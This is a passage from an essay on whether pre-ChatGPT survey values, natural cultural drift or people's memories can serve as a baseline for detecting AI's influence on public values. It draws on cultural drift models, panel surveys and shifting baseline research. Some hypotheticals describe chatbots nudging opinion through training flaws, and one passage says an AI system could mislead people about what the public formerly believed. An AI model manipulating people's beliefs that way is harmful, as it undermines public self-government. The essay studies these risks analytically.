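An earlier date would remove more of this influence, but the values would be more out of date. The fifth wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2005 to 2009, before most people had an algorithmic feed. In Gallup's poll of June 2006, 39% of Americans wanted less immigration and only 17% wanted more. A chatbot that followed those figures would reflect what the public thought 20 years ago, and many of those people have since died.

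A defender of the pre-ChatGPT standard can reply that the date only has to come before the influence under study. A tenant who reads the electricity meter on moving in can later work out how much electricity the household has used since, without knowing the previous tenant's habits. In the same way, researchers can use a survey from early 2022 to measure how far opinion has moved since chatbots became popular, whatever moved it before then.

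I think this is a sound defence of the snapshot as a measuring tool.

The record of public values from just before ChatGPT cannot be treated as the authentic values of a public free from AI, because no such public existed in 2022.

### Questions that nobody had asked

Surveys conducted before ChatGPT contain few answers to questions that arose later, such as whether a chatbot may tell a lonely user that it loves them, or whether an AI agent should report its owner to the police. The European Social Survey's tenth round included a module on digital social contacts (SWISSUbase, *European Social Survey 2021 (Round 10)*), but the contacts were between people.

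Pollsters asked some general questions about AI before ChatGPT. In November 2021, Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 18% were more excited than concerned. But detailed measurement came late, so on many questions about AI, the earliest data date from after AI began influencing people's values. In August 2025, ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) was still recommending that household surveys adopt a common definition of AI.

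Supporters of the snapshot can try to infer the missing answers from broader values. The World Values Survey asked whether governments should have the right to monitor emails, which seems relevant to whether a chatbot should remember private conversations. But a person who objects to government surveillance may be happy for an assistant to remember their allergies. Someone has to decide how far the old answer extends to the new case, and they will use today's values to do it. It would be more honest to apply the snapshot only to questions people actually answered, and to accept that it will cover a shrinking share of what matters.

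### The errors of the time

A snapshot also preserves whatever the public got wrong at the time. In 1958, when Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between Black and white people, 4% approved. Approval was 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021.

Television was still fairly new in 1958, and people worried about its influence much as they now worry about AI's. If officials had frozen that year's values as a safeguard, the stronger version of the proposal would have required broadcasters to keep treating mixed marriages as wrong, and the weaker version would have made the 90-point rise in approval one of the most suspect changes of the century. But influence from a new medium can be part of how a society corrects itself. Television probably did contribute to the rise, since news footage of police attacking civil rights marchers reached millions of homes in the 1960s.

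The example does rely on hindsight. People in 2021 judged the values of 1958 by their own, and any public that has changed its mind will tend to see the change as progress. But the objection to keeping pre-ChatGPT values as the standard requires only that some current values are probably mistaken, not that anyone knows which. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that almost every society has committed serious wrongs without recognising them, and that ours is unlikely to be the exception.

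A better reply is that the snapshot could record people's principles along with their verdicts. In 1944, the economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that white Americans' treatment of Black Americans contradicted their own professed belief in equality. A snapshot that included this belief would have contained both the 4% and grounds for correcting it, but no survey can settle which of the two should change. Deciding that means going beyond the record to work out what people would think if they were more consistent, which is a form of idealized reflection.

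### Can a past majority bind a later one?

Even if the public of 2022 had been right about everything, people today could ask why its opinions should bind them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that period, which for a snapshot of public values from 2022 would mean 2041.

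Madison replied in February 1790 that the living also inherit benefits, such as the results of a war of independence, and may fairly inherit the debts that paid for them. He argued that laws that kept expiring would make property insecure and encourage factions. He added that people who could repeal a law but leave it in place can be taken to consent to it. That argument could support a snapshot of public values that people can repeal, but not one that a company writes into its chatbots without asking the public.

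Later writers defended lasting rules as a form of precommitment, in which people limit their own future choices because they expect to be tempted or misled. In the best-known example, which gave Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) its title, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Similarly, a public that expects AI systems to be persuasive might sensibly decide in advance not to trust every opinion it forms after listening to them.

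The people surveyed made no such decision, however. Ulysses gave the order himself and knew what it was for, whereas someone who told an interviewer in 2018 that divorce is justifiable was not deciding how chatbots should behave in 2030. Elster later accepted, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves.

Stephen Holmes gave a different defence in 1988. He argued that constitutional rules also enable majorities, which need rules about elections and free speech to form and govern. This is a strong argument for fixing procedures. It would support a lasting ban on chatbots that secretly campaign for a party, because the ban helps later majorities make up their own minds. It gives little support to freezing the majority's view on immigration, which would only favour one of the opinions that later majorities might hold.

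Supporters of a binding snapshot also argue that it binds software, not citizens. People could still change their minds and vote accordingly while their chatbots followed the values of 2022. A constitution differs in this respect, but the difference matters less as people rely on AI for more of their work and advice. In the Google DeepMind model, assistants that favoured their users' past values left those users further behind changing conditions. Assistants tied to 2022 could have a similar effect on a whole population.

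Today's public could also choose to adopt the snapshot, perhaps with a rule that developers may depart from it only after two successive surveys show a large majority for the change. This would be a genuine precommitment, similar to the demanding procedures many countries use to amend their constitutions. But the snapshot's authority would then come from people who adopted it after four years in which chatbots could influence them, and no longer from its having been taken before ChatGPT.

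### Using the record as an alarm

Most of these objections lose their force if the record of earlier values is used only to decide when a change needs investigation. If public values later move far from the record, researchers have to look for the cause, and a developer might agree not to train its next model on the new answers until they have reported. If the change turns out to have good reasons behind it, the new values are accepted.

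Researchers would need a threshold for how large a change to flag, and past surveys can help them set one. In Gallup's series, the share of Americans who want less immigration fell by 9 points in the four years after July 2022. The share in the summer polls had also changed by at least 9 points in 7 of the 18 four-year periods that ended between 2005 and 2022. A 9-point threshold would therefore have flagged changes frequently before ChatGPT existed.

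A sensible rule would have flagged the 17-point rise between 2022 and 2024, because the summer figure never moved by more than 10 points in two years from 2001 to 2022. Investigators would then have found likely causes other than AI. The share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88% in 2024 to 48% in 2026, and Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* attributes the sharp swings in their views since 2024 to falling illegal immigration, a new president and changes in what politicians said. These explanations are plausible, but they are based on the timing of events and do not rule out some contribution from AI. Researchers can use such a rule to decide which changes to investigate, but they still need the methods used to study television and social media to find the causes.

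An alarm triggered only by departures from pre-ChatGPT values also misses any influence that keeps opinion steady, as the assistants' influence did in the Google DeepMind model. It would also lead to questioning people who changed their minds for good reasons but not people who kept their prejudices.

### Updating the snapshot

One compromise is to replace the record every few years. The World Values Survey already plans a new wave about every five years. World Values Survey (2025) reports that the eighth wave began in January 2024 and should cover more than 80 countries. Each new record would include new questions and people who had reached adulthood since the last one, and past majorities would bind later ones for only a few years.

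A baseline updated after 2022 can hide AI's influence because it records a public that has been using AI. Suppose chatbots raise support for some policy by 2 points a year, and researchers investigate only if support has moved by 10 points since the last snapshot. If they take a new snapshot every four years, each comparison shows a rise of 8 points, so they never investigate, even though support rises by 40 points over 20 years. A comparison with the original record would have triggered an investigation in the fifth year.

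The effect can be worse if developers also use the snapshot as an alignment target. In another invented example, 40% of people support a policy, and support would stay at that level without AI. A flaw in training makes each new chatbot present the policy as 4 percentage points more popular than the latest snapshot shows. Between releases, public support moves halfway towards the chatbot's figure.

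| | Start | After 1 release | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot fixed at 40% | 40% | 42% | 43% | 43.5% | almost 44% |
| Snapshot updated at each release | 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% | 60% |

The chatbot's figure stays at 44% with the fixed snapshot, so public support can never pass that level. When the snapshot is updated, each release starts from the support that the previous release helped to create, and the same small flaw eventually turns a minority view into a majority one. Real opinion would not follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why the frequency of updates matters less than which changes in opinion they include.

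Developers could try to update the snapshot only with changes that AI did not cause, but they would need to estimate how values would have developed without AI, which the snapshot was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they could include every change that happened in an acceptable way, even if AI contributed to it. They would then need a test of what is acceptable, and that test would set the standard instead of the date. A more modest precaution is to keep every old snapshot and compare new surveys with the first as well as the latest. This would reveal the slow 40-point rise, though researchers would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

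## Does natural cultural change tell us which values are uninfluenced?

Natural cultural change does not show which values are uninfluenced, because people's values always change under some influence. It is still an appealing baseline. Values were changing long before AI, so perhaps the changes that would have happened anyway belong to the society itself, and only those AI adds are suspect. Much of this appeal comes from the word "natural", which people use in at least four ways.

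### Four meanings of "natural"

A "natural" change can mean one that happens at random, one that nobody aimed at, one that arises within a society instead of coming from outside, or one that AI did not cause. The table applies these four meanings to five invented reasons why support for a four-day working week might rise.

| Cause of the rise | Random | Aimed at by nobody | From within the society | Not caused by AI |
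|---|---|---|---|---|
| People copy whichever colleague they happen to meet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recession abroad destroys jobs, and people want to share out the work | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A trade union runs a campaign | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign government secretly pays newspapers to back the policy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A local company's chatbot favours the policy because of an unnoticed flaw in its training | No | Yes | Yes | No |

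Arguments about AI often treat evidence for one column as evidence for another. Someone may correctly observe that AI chatbots did not cause the trend from before 2022, then conclude that nobody steered it, and finally that the public chose it freely. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and the secret foreign campaign fits only the first description, that AI chatbots were not the cause. A company can make the reverse mistake by pointing out that nobody designed its chatbot to favour the four-day week, which may be true even though the chatbot changed people's minds.

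### Change by chance

Researchers who study culture use "drift", an idea borrowed from genetics, for change that results purely from chance in who copies whom. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a simple model of it. Each of N people has one variant of something, such as a first name. At every step, N new people replace them. Each new person invents a new variant with probability μ, and otherwise copies a randomly chosen person from the step before. The model is called "neutral" because no variant is better than any other.

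In the illustration, 15 people start with 15 different variants and three people each invent a new one at every step, so μ is 3/15, or 0.2. After three steps, one variant has appeared six times and nine others have appeared only once, although no variant had any advantage.

The same process can move opinion. Suppose five people out of ten support a policy, and ten newcomers each copy one of them at random. There is only a 25% chance that exactly five newcomers will support it, and a 34% chance that support will jump to 70% or more, or drop to 30% or less. In larger groups, chance matters less. If a share p of the population supports the policy, the typical random change in one step is:

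typical change = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Starting from 50% support, that is about 16 percentage points for 10 people, 1.6 points for 1,000 and 0.05 points for a million. Rises and falls are equally likely from that starting point, but the changes add up over many steps.

Bentley and colleagues compared the model with American first names, patent citations and the decorations on 7,000-year-old pottery from western Germany. In all three, a few variants were extremely common and most were rare, which is what random copying produces. Patent citations fitted the model less well, perhaps because the law requires inventors to cite relevant earlier work.

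This does not mean that parents choose names at random. Bentley and colleagues warn that if the advantages of different variants keep changing, the results can look just like random copying. They add that even if the variants in use are neutral, it doesn't follow that people would accept any variant. By the same reasoning, opinion in a country might drift between a 35-hour and a 40-hour working week while almost everyone continues to reject slavery.

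The drift model is most useful as a point of comparison. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) found that drift could explain 50 years of changes in the popularity of dog breeds in the United States, except for large swings in some breeds. Researchers could try the same with values, treating drift as the natural background and investigating any change too large or too steady to be chance.

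### Testing for more than chance

Geneticists test for this with the Frequency Increment Test. Researchers take a series of measurements and divide each change by the typical size of random changes at that level of popularity over that length of time. If only chance is at work, the results should average about zero. Researchers then check whether the average is too far from zero to be explained by chance, given how much the results vary. They don't need to know N, because they can estimate the size of the random changes from the data.

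Here are two invented series of surveys, taken at equal intervals:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Survey 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 40% | 43% | 45% | 49% | 52% |
| Uneven rise | 40% | 49% | 43% | 53% | 52% |

Support rises by 12 points in both the steady trend and the uneven one. Chance alone would produce a trend as consistent as the steady one about once in 200 cases, so the test rejects drift for that trend. Chance would produce a trend as consistent as the uneven one about half the time, so the test does not reject drift for it. This means that chance could explain the uneven rise, not that the rise was random.

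Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied the test to English grammar in *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016), an early version of a study published in *Nature* in 2017. They collected about 704,000 past-tense uses of 36 verbs with two competing forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", from American texts written between 1810 and 2009. They could reject drift for only six verbs. Linguists had expected regular forms to replace irregular ones, but in four of the six cases, including "snuck", the irregular form was gaining.

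With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two verbs would have passed by luck. But the results for all 36 verbs together were very unlikely under pure chance.

The researchers also studied how English speakers came to say "You did not ask" instead of "You asked not". They could reject drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions, where "do" had appeared first. They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency or ease. If they are right, a single change can begin at random and continue for other reasons.

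The verdicts depend on the method, though. Ahern and colleagues could not reject drift for "burned" and "burnt" or for "spilled" and "spilt". *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) used a different technique and found clear evidence against drift for both pairs and for at least 16 other verbs.

### Could the test reveal AI's influence?

A test like this would be poor at detecting AI's influence on values, because the alternative to drift is selection, which covers anything that gives one variant an advantage. Ahern and colleagues count people's preference for one form as selection, and *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) also counts decisions by official language bodies. For values, selection would include good arguments, price rises, advertising and chatbots, and the test cannot tell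 them apart. There may also be a process that is neither drift nor selection. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes simulations in which a variant keeps gaining popularity just because it has been gaining popularity.

Drift would also be too easy to reject in a large country. If a million people copied one another at random, even 200 rounds of copying would typically move opinion by less than one percentage point. Almost any change a national poll could detect would therefore count as selection, whether or not AI was involved.

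Yet AI could also make drift larger. Suppose the million people all copy ten individuals picked at random, instead of copying one another. Opinion then swings about as much as it would in a group of ten, around 16 points in a single round. Similarly, if many people take their opinions from the same few chatbots, and each chatbot's leanings are an accident of its training, public opinion could swing widely and erratically. The test might classify these swings as chance, even though AI caused them. A random process can still influence people, as the random feed did in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues.

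Even a test that perfectly separated chance from selection would not show whether a change was legitimate. Few people would attribute Americans' growing approval of marriage between Black and white people to chance. People had reasons to change their minds, and adopting a view for reasons is a form of selection. Randomness doesn't give values any authority either. If support for the four-day week reached 60% only because people had copied whoever they happened to meet, its supporters would have no better case than when they were a minority.

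### How often people change their minds for good

Repeated surveys of the same people are another way to see how values normally change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two theories using data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of Americans between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. Under "active updating", people revise their views and keep the new ones until something changes them again. Under "settled dispositions", people have a stable tendency from early life, and their answers vary around it.

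The theories make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, their second answer should be the better guide to the third, because it includes any recent change of mind. If they are settled, the first and second answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey estimated:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ of 0.5 means the two earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests settled dispositions. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of lasting change. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one overall, and α is a constant that applies to everyone.

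One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had merely wavered, about half, or 129, should have repeated their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. This is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

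About 40% of 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour showed no sign of lasting change, and no question showed such change in more than 5% of people. By contrast, all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was growing too, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to cohort replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones.

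Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same surveys with another method. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of their 536 comparisons and active updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. However, four years may be too short to judge. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer studies that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

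These results suggest a rough test. If lasting changes of mind were rare before chatbots, a sharp increase across many subjects would deserve investigation. But the method would miss a change that AI caused equally in everyone. Suppose chatbots made every adult five points more favourable to some policy, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the second and third interviews. The model would add the five points to α and leave φ unchanged, so it would not count this lasting change as updating. Researchers would also have to look at the averages, which would show the shift but not its cause.

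Treating settled values as the natural ones would also be a mistake. Someone who has held a view since they were 18 got it from parents, school, friends and television, and had less chance to question it than an adult has to question a chatbot.

### A change of mind or a slip?

When someone gives a new answer to a moral question, it can be hard to tell whether they have changed their mind. In the 2026 conference paper *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this by showing participants pairs of imaginary patients and asking which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink.

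The analysis covers 404 people who completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on how hard it was, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. Researchers studying how chatbots affect moral judgments could mistake these reversals for persuasion if they had no comparison group.

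Keswani and colleagues also worked out which considerations seemed to guide each person in each session. Answers and apparent reasoning were both relatively stable for 147 people, and neither was for 153. Another 49 gave stable answers while their apparent reasoning shifted, and 55 had stable apparent reasoning but shifting answers. Models that learned each person's preferences were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for people unstable in both respects than for those stable in both.

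The people with stable answers relied on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to respect the first kind of change and ignore the second. The recorded choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

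In this study, randomness counts against a change in a person's answer, so an answer that flips because someone's attention wandered should not guide an AI system. People who treat random cultural drift as natural and therefore acceptable have to explain why randomness should count in favour of a whole society's new values when it counts against one person's.

### Does being natural make a change better?

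The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that the word "natural" had done great damage to moral thinking. His essay *Nature*, published in 1874 after his death, distinguishes two main meanings. If nature is everything that happens, people cannot help following it, so the advice to do so is empty. If nature is what happens without human intervention, following it is "irrational and immoral". It is irrational because the point of acting is to change how things would otherwise go. It is immoral because people would be hanged for causing the harm that storms, famines and disease cause.

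Cultural change is not natural in that second sense, since it consists of what people do. But Mill also mentions a looser sense, in which a person's natural state is "that which he was until some special cause had acted upon him", or what he would be without that cause. If the special cause is AI, the first definition gives the snapshot baseline and the second gives the no-AI counterfactual. Mill's examples show why neither is automatically the right baseline. One person is naturally dull but has become intelligent through study, and another is naturally cheerful but has been soured by misfortune. Undoing the study would make the first person worse off, while undoing the misfortune would make the second better off.

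A defender could object that Mill was mostly writing about hurricanes and instincts, whereas cultures change as people learn from experience and argue with each other. That difference is real, but it means the new values get their authority from the learning and the arguments, whether or not the change was natural.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related point about American law in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). The title refers to a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a New York limit on bakery employees' hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The 1895 law had barred them from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts. The existing distribution of wealth and rights rested on rules of property and contract that courts had made and the state enforced. Sunstein argued that the judges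 saw this distribution as part of nature, and so treated leaving it alone as neutral and changing it as interference.

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, David Bernstein challenged this account of what the judges believed. Sunstein (2003) conceded in *Reply* that the original article "was not a work of legal history", though he thought Bernstein's picture was incomplete. Their dispute about the judges doesn't affect the general argument, which applies well to public values. Before chatbots, people formed their opinions under the influence of school curricula, broadcasting laws, advertising and social media ranking algorithms, all of which someone chose. A government that treats the result as neutral, and only AI as interference, favours whoever had influence under the old arrangements.

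The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultural change can be dangerous when nothing corrects it. He compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver corrects the steering quickly enough. Three centuries ago, he says, there were hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful habits, and their neighbours replaced them. Now elites share something close to a single world culture, it changes fast, and cultures hardly ever die. Harmful norms can therefore spread everywhere and persist. His main example is falling birth rates.

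Hanson uses "drift" much more broadly than geneticists do. He includes random wandering, a predictable return to the habits of our foraging ancestors, and the work of activists who set out to change culture. These are natural in different senses, and the activists' work isn't natural if that means unplanned. His standard is also open to dispute. He calls a culture "maladaptive" if it will tend to die out, but that doesn't make its values wrong. A society that abolished slavery would have been right to do so even if a neighbour that kept it had grown faster.

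A weaker version of Hanson's argument is more convincing. A cultural change can do harm even if nobody planned it, and the culture may not notice the harm in time. The economist Nathan Nunn reaches a similar conclusion from a more conventional starting point. He argues that relying on tradition can be a good strategy, but that traditions evolve slowly, so they may stop being useful when the world changes.

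### Many influences instead of none

A better defence of the world before chatbots as a baseline is that, although people's values were not free of influence, the influences came from many sources and partly cancelled each other out. A newspaper might push its readers one way while their union, church and relatives pushed them in other directions.

Some simple statistics show how much protection this could give. Suppose each source typically pushes people 10 points in one direction or the other on some question, and people weigh their n sources equally. If r is the correlation between the sources' slants (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), the typical combined push is:

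combined push = 10 × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

One source alone moves people 10 points. Twenty-five independent sources together move them only 2 points, even though none of the 25 is neutral. But if the sources' influences have a correlation of 0.5, the 25 move people about 7 points, and adding more such sources, however many, barely reduces that. Independence therefore matters more than the number of sources, and a choice of ten chatbots may offer little protection if their developers trained them on similar text with similar methods.

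The television studies are consistent with this, since Russia's only independent national channel moved far more votes than Fox News, which had many competitors. Several sources also let people check one against another, which the formula leaves out. A reader who sees two newspapers disagree about a policy learns that the question needs looking into. Hanson's argument supports variety for a similar reason, since separate cultures can learn from each other's mistakes.

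Variety does not protect people from a prejudice that all their sources share. Americans in 1958 had plenty of newspapers, churches and clubs, yet hardly any Americans approved of interracial marriage. Valuing variety also gives no reason to prefer a society simply because it has no AI. A chatbot adds a source for someone who has only ever read one newspaper and keeps reading it. It reduces variety when someone gives up newspapers, search engines and conversations with friends for it, even if their opinions have not yet changed.

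## Can a society notice that its own baseline is moving?

People usually notice when public values change a lot, but without records they misjudge the size of the change and forget that their own views changed too. This is a problem for any baseline that relies on people's sense of what was normal before AI. Ecologists study a similar problem called shifting baseline syndrome, in which people's idea of a normal environment changes along with the environment.

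### Shifting baselines at sea

The biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the idea of shifting baselines in 1995 to explain why fisheries scientists underestimated how far fish stocks had fallen. Scientists judged losses against the stocks they had known at the start of their careers. By the time they retired there were fewer fish, and their successors took the smaller stocks as normal, so each generation saw only the part of the decline that happened during its own career.

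Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as the youngest had on theirs.

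Part of this difference is unsurprising, since someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances to make a record catch and more time to watch species disappear. It is more telling that few young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, although people still alive could remember when they were.

In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues argued that researchers should diagnose shifting baseline syndrome only if the environment has changed and people's reports of change fit independent biological data. If older people then know more about past conditions than younger people do, the younger ones have "generational amnesia", because nobody passed the knowledge on to them. "Personal amnesia" affects people who lived through the change but now believe that things were always as they are today.

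*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of the syndrome in how the British public perceives birds. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), participants ranked the species they recognised by how common each was at the time of the survey and how common it had been when they were 18. All age groups had similar views of the present, but older people's memories of the past fitted the biological records better, even though they had to think back further. The researchers call this generational amnesia. Another possible explanation is that younger people paid less attention to birds when they were 18.

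The syndrome seems to be common. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to have lower expectations of the environment, on matters from pollution to climate. But it does not affect everyone. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* found that experience had no significant effect on people's estimates of the current and maximum past abundance of six species, or on how abundant they thought the species should be. Perhaps people who work with wildlife counts depend less on memory.

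### Eight points per generation

The same mechanism could hide a change in values. Suppose support for letting AI systems make medical decisions without a doctor rises by 8 percentage points per generation, and people notice a change only if it exceeds 10 points in their lifetime.

| Generation | Support in its youth | Support in its old age | Change it lives through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
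| 2 | 38% | 46% | 8 points |
| 3 | 46% | 54% | 8 points |
| 4 | 54% | 62% | 8 points |
| 5 | 62% | 70% | 8 points |

After five generations, support has risen by 40 points and a minority view has become that of a large majority, yet nobody has noticed. A snapshot that researchers replace every few years can hide a change in the same way, but here the baseline disappears as the people who remember it die, without anyone deciding to replace it.

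The example depends on people knowing nothing about the time before their own youth. If the second generation knew what their parents' generation had thought when young, they could compare 46% with 30% and see a difference of 16 points, well above the threshold. So the change stays hidden only if older people do not pass on what they remember, or remember it wrongly.

Memory matters even more if AI changes values quickly. Chatbots have been popular for only four years, and most people who use them were adults before ChatGPT came out. These people experienced the earlier conditions, so the danger for now is personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced.

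### How well do people remember their own views?

People remember their former opinions badly, and their mistakes tend to go in one direction. *Measuring Once Twice* (Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf, 2009) is probably the best test, because it compares people's memories with what they had said 11 years earlier. The data come from *Sociaal Culturele Ontwikkelingen in Nederland, SOCON panel 1995-2006*, for which researchers resurveyed people from a nationally representative Dutch survey, mainly to test their recall. In 2006, participants tried to remember their 1995 attitudes to euthanasia, homosexuality and the presence of migrants.

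Jaspers and colleagues found a strong consistency bias, in which people remembered their old attitudes as closer to their current ones than they had been. These errors did not cancel out across the sample, so the recalled answers also distorted the overall trend. People who said they were more certain remembered better, but hardly any other group did. The recalled answers were still of some use for modelling the causes of people's attitudes, where they gave much the same results as the original answers.

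The bias can appear within months. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 presidential election. In May they rated the leading candidates from 0 to 100. Just before the November vote, those who returned rated them again, then tried to repeat the answers they had given in May. People who had changed their minds about a candidate remembered their earlier view as closer to their new one than it had been. In January, the researchers explained this bias to participants and asked whether it might have affected them. According to PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters*, the vast majority did not acknowledge that it might have.

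Memories of the pandemic show a similar pattern. In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues studied 10,776 people in 11 countries. Their memories of how much risk they had perceived and how far they had trusted institutions depended strongly on their views at the time of recall.

Researchers therefore can't measure AI's influence by asking people how much their views have changed since they began using chatbots. Suppose someone's support for AI companions for children rises from 40 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their memory of the old view moves three quarters of the way towards the new one. They will remember starting at 55 and report a change of 5 points instead of 20.

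### How well do people know what society used to think?

*Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (Mastroianni and Dana, 2022) found that Americans more often overestimate than underestimate how far public opinion has moved. If shifting baseline syndrome worked for values as it does for fish, they would more often underestimate it, because they would assume that past generations thought much as people do now. Each of the 943 people in the study's nationally representative sample saw 20 of 51 poll questions, on subjects such as gun control and women in politics, and estimated how the public had answered in the earliest and latest years with data. Mastroianni also describes the research in the essay *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*.

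The average estimate of the change in opinion was too large on 57% of the questions and too small on 20%. On another 20%, people got the direction wrong, for example by thinking that support for banning handguns had risen since 1987 when it had fallen. Older people did no better than younger ones, however far back the question went, so having lived through the period did not seem to help. Mastroianni and Dana think people rely on a broadly true but exaggerated stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal.

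Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reply that this test requires a pollster's precision. They reanalysed these data together with two other American studies, 2,236 people in total. Perceived changes, averaged across participants, correlated with the real ones at just over 0.7. On a typical question, about 70% of those who thought opinion had changed got the direction right. Almost everyone could also tell, at least roughly, which attitudes had changed more than others.

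The two papers are compatible, because a correlation does not show whether people get the size of changes right. If everyone thought every change was twice as large as it was, the correlation would be a perfect 1. People seem to have a fair idea of what has changed but a poor idea of how much. They are also much better at getting the direction right when a change is large, which makes small, slow changes like the 8 points in the example the easiest to miss. But Vartanova and colleagues found that people underestimate the fastest changes too, such as the growth in support for same-sex marriage.

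People may therefore notice that society has changed without noticing that they changed with it. This is only plausible, because it combines results from studies of personal and social memory that tested different people. If it is true, public debate about AI would be confusing, because many people might believe that chatbots had transformed everyone's values except their own.

Mistakes about the past also affect what people think a government may do. Mastroianni and Dana asked people to imagine that half the public supported banning the death penalty. Participants thought Congress would be more justified in passing a ban if support had risen from 33% to 50% than if it had fallen from 67%. Someone who misled the public about its former opinions could therefore change which laws people consider legitimate, and an AI system that people ask about the past would be well placed to do so.

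Long-term monitoring is the practical remedy for values, as it is for wildlife. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation to the next*, one of the researchers warns that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. For values, this means asking the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the dated answers, as the surveys from before ChatGPT already do. To tell whether AI caused a change, researchers still need comparison groups.

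### Judging values with values

Even good records are less useful for noticing a change in values than a change in fish populations, because people may judge their past values by their current ones. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* used physical evidence to reconstruct where young New Zealand snapper once lived, and found that they had moved from estuaries to saltier water as their old habitats deteriorated. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and a fisher who sees it can recognise a loss because fishers still want plenty of fish.

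People judge an old survey of values by the values they hold now. If someone who approves of AI making medical decisions learns that only 30% of people once did, they may conclude that people used to be too cautious. The survey shows them what people used to think but gives them no reason to regret the change. They may still find a reason elsewhere, since people's values rarely all change at once. They may care as much as ever about honesty, for example, and would object on learning that a company had changed their mind by hiding its system's failures.

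The words people use to express values can also change in meaning. A 2018 experiment by David Levari and colleagues showed this by asking people to pick out the blue dots from hundreds that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers had warned them and paid them to be consistent. Moral judgments shifted in the same way. When clearly unethical research proposals became rarer, participants began rejecting proposals they would earlier have accepted.

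A survey could find the same share of people opposed to "unfair treatment" for 50 years while their idea of unfair treatment changed completely. Researchers would be more likely to detect this change if they also asked about specific cases, such as whether a landlord may turn away a tenant because of the tenant's religion.

### When the change is an improvement

Ecologists can usually assume that a collapse in fish stocks is bad, but people who study values can't assume the same of a 40-point change, even if nobody noticed it. Americans' growing acceptance of interracial marriage, for example, was one of the changes that Mastroianni and Dana's participants underestimated most. Environmental research also allows for unnoticed improvements. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* defines shifting baseline syndrome as misjudging how far nature has been degraded or improved.

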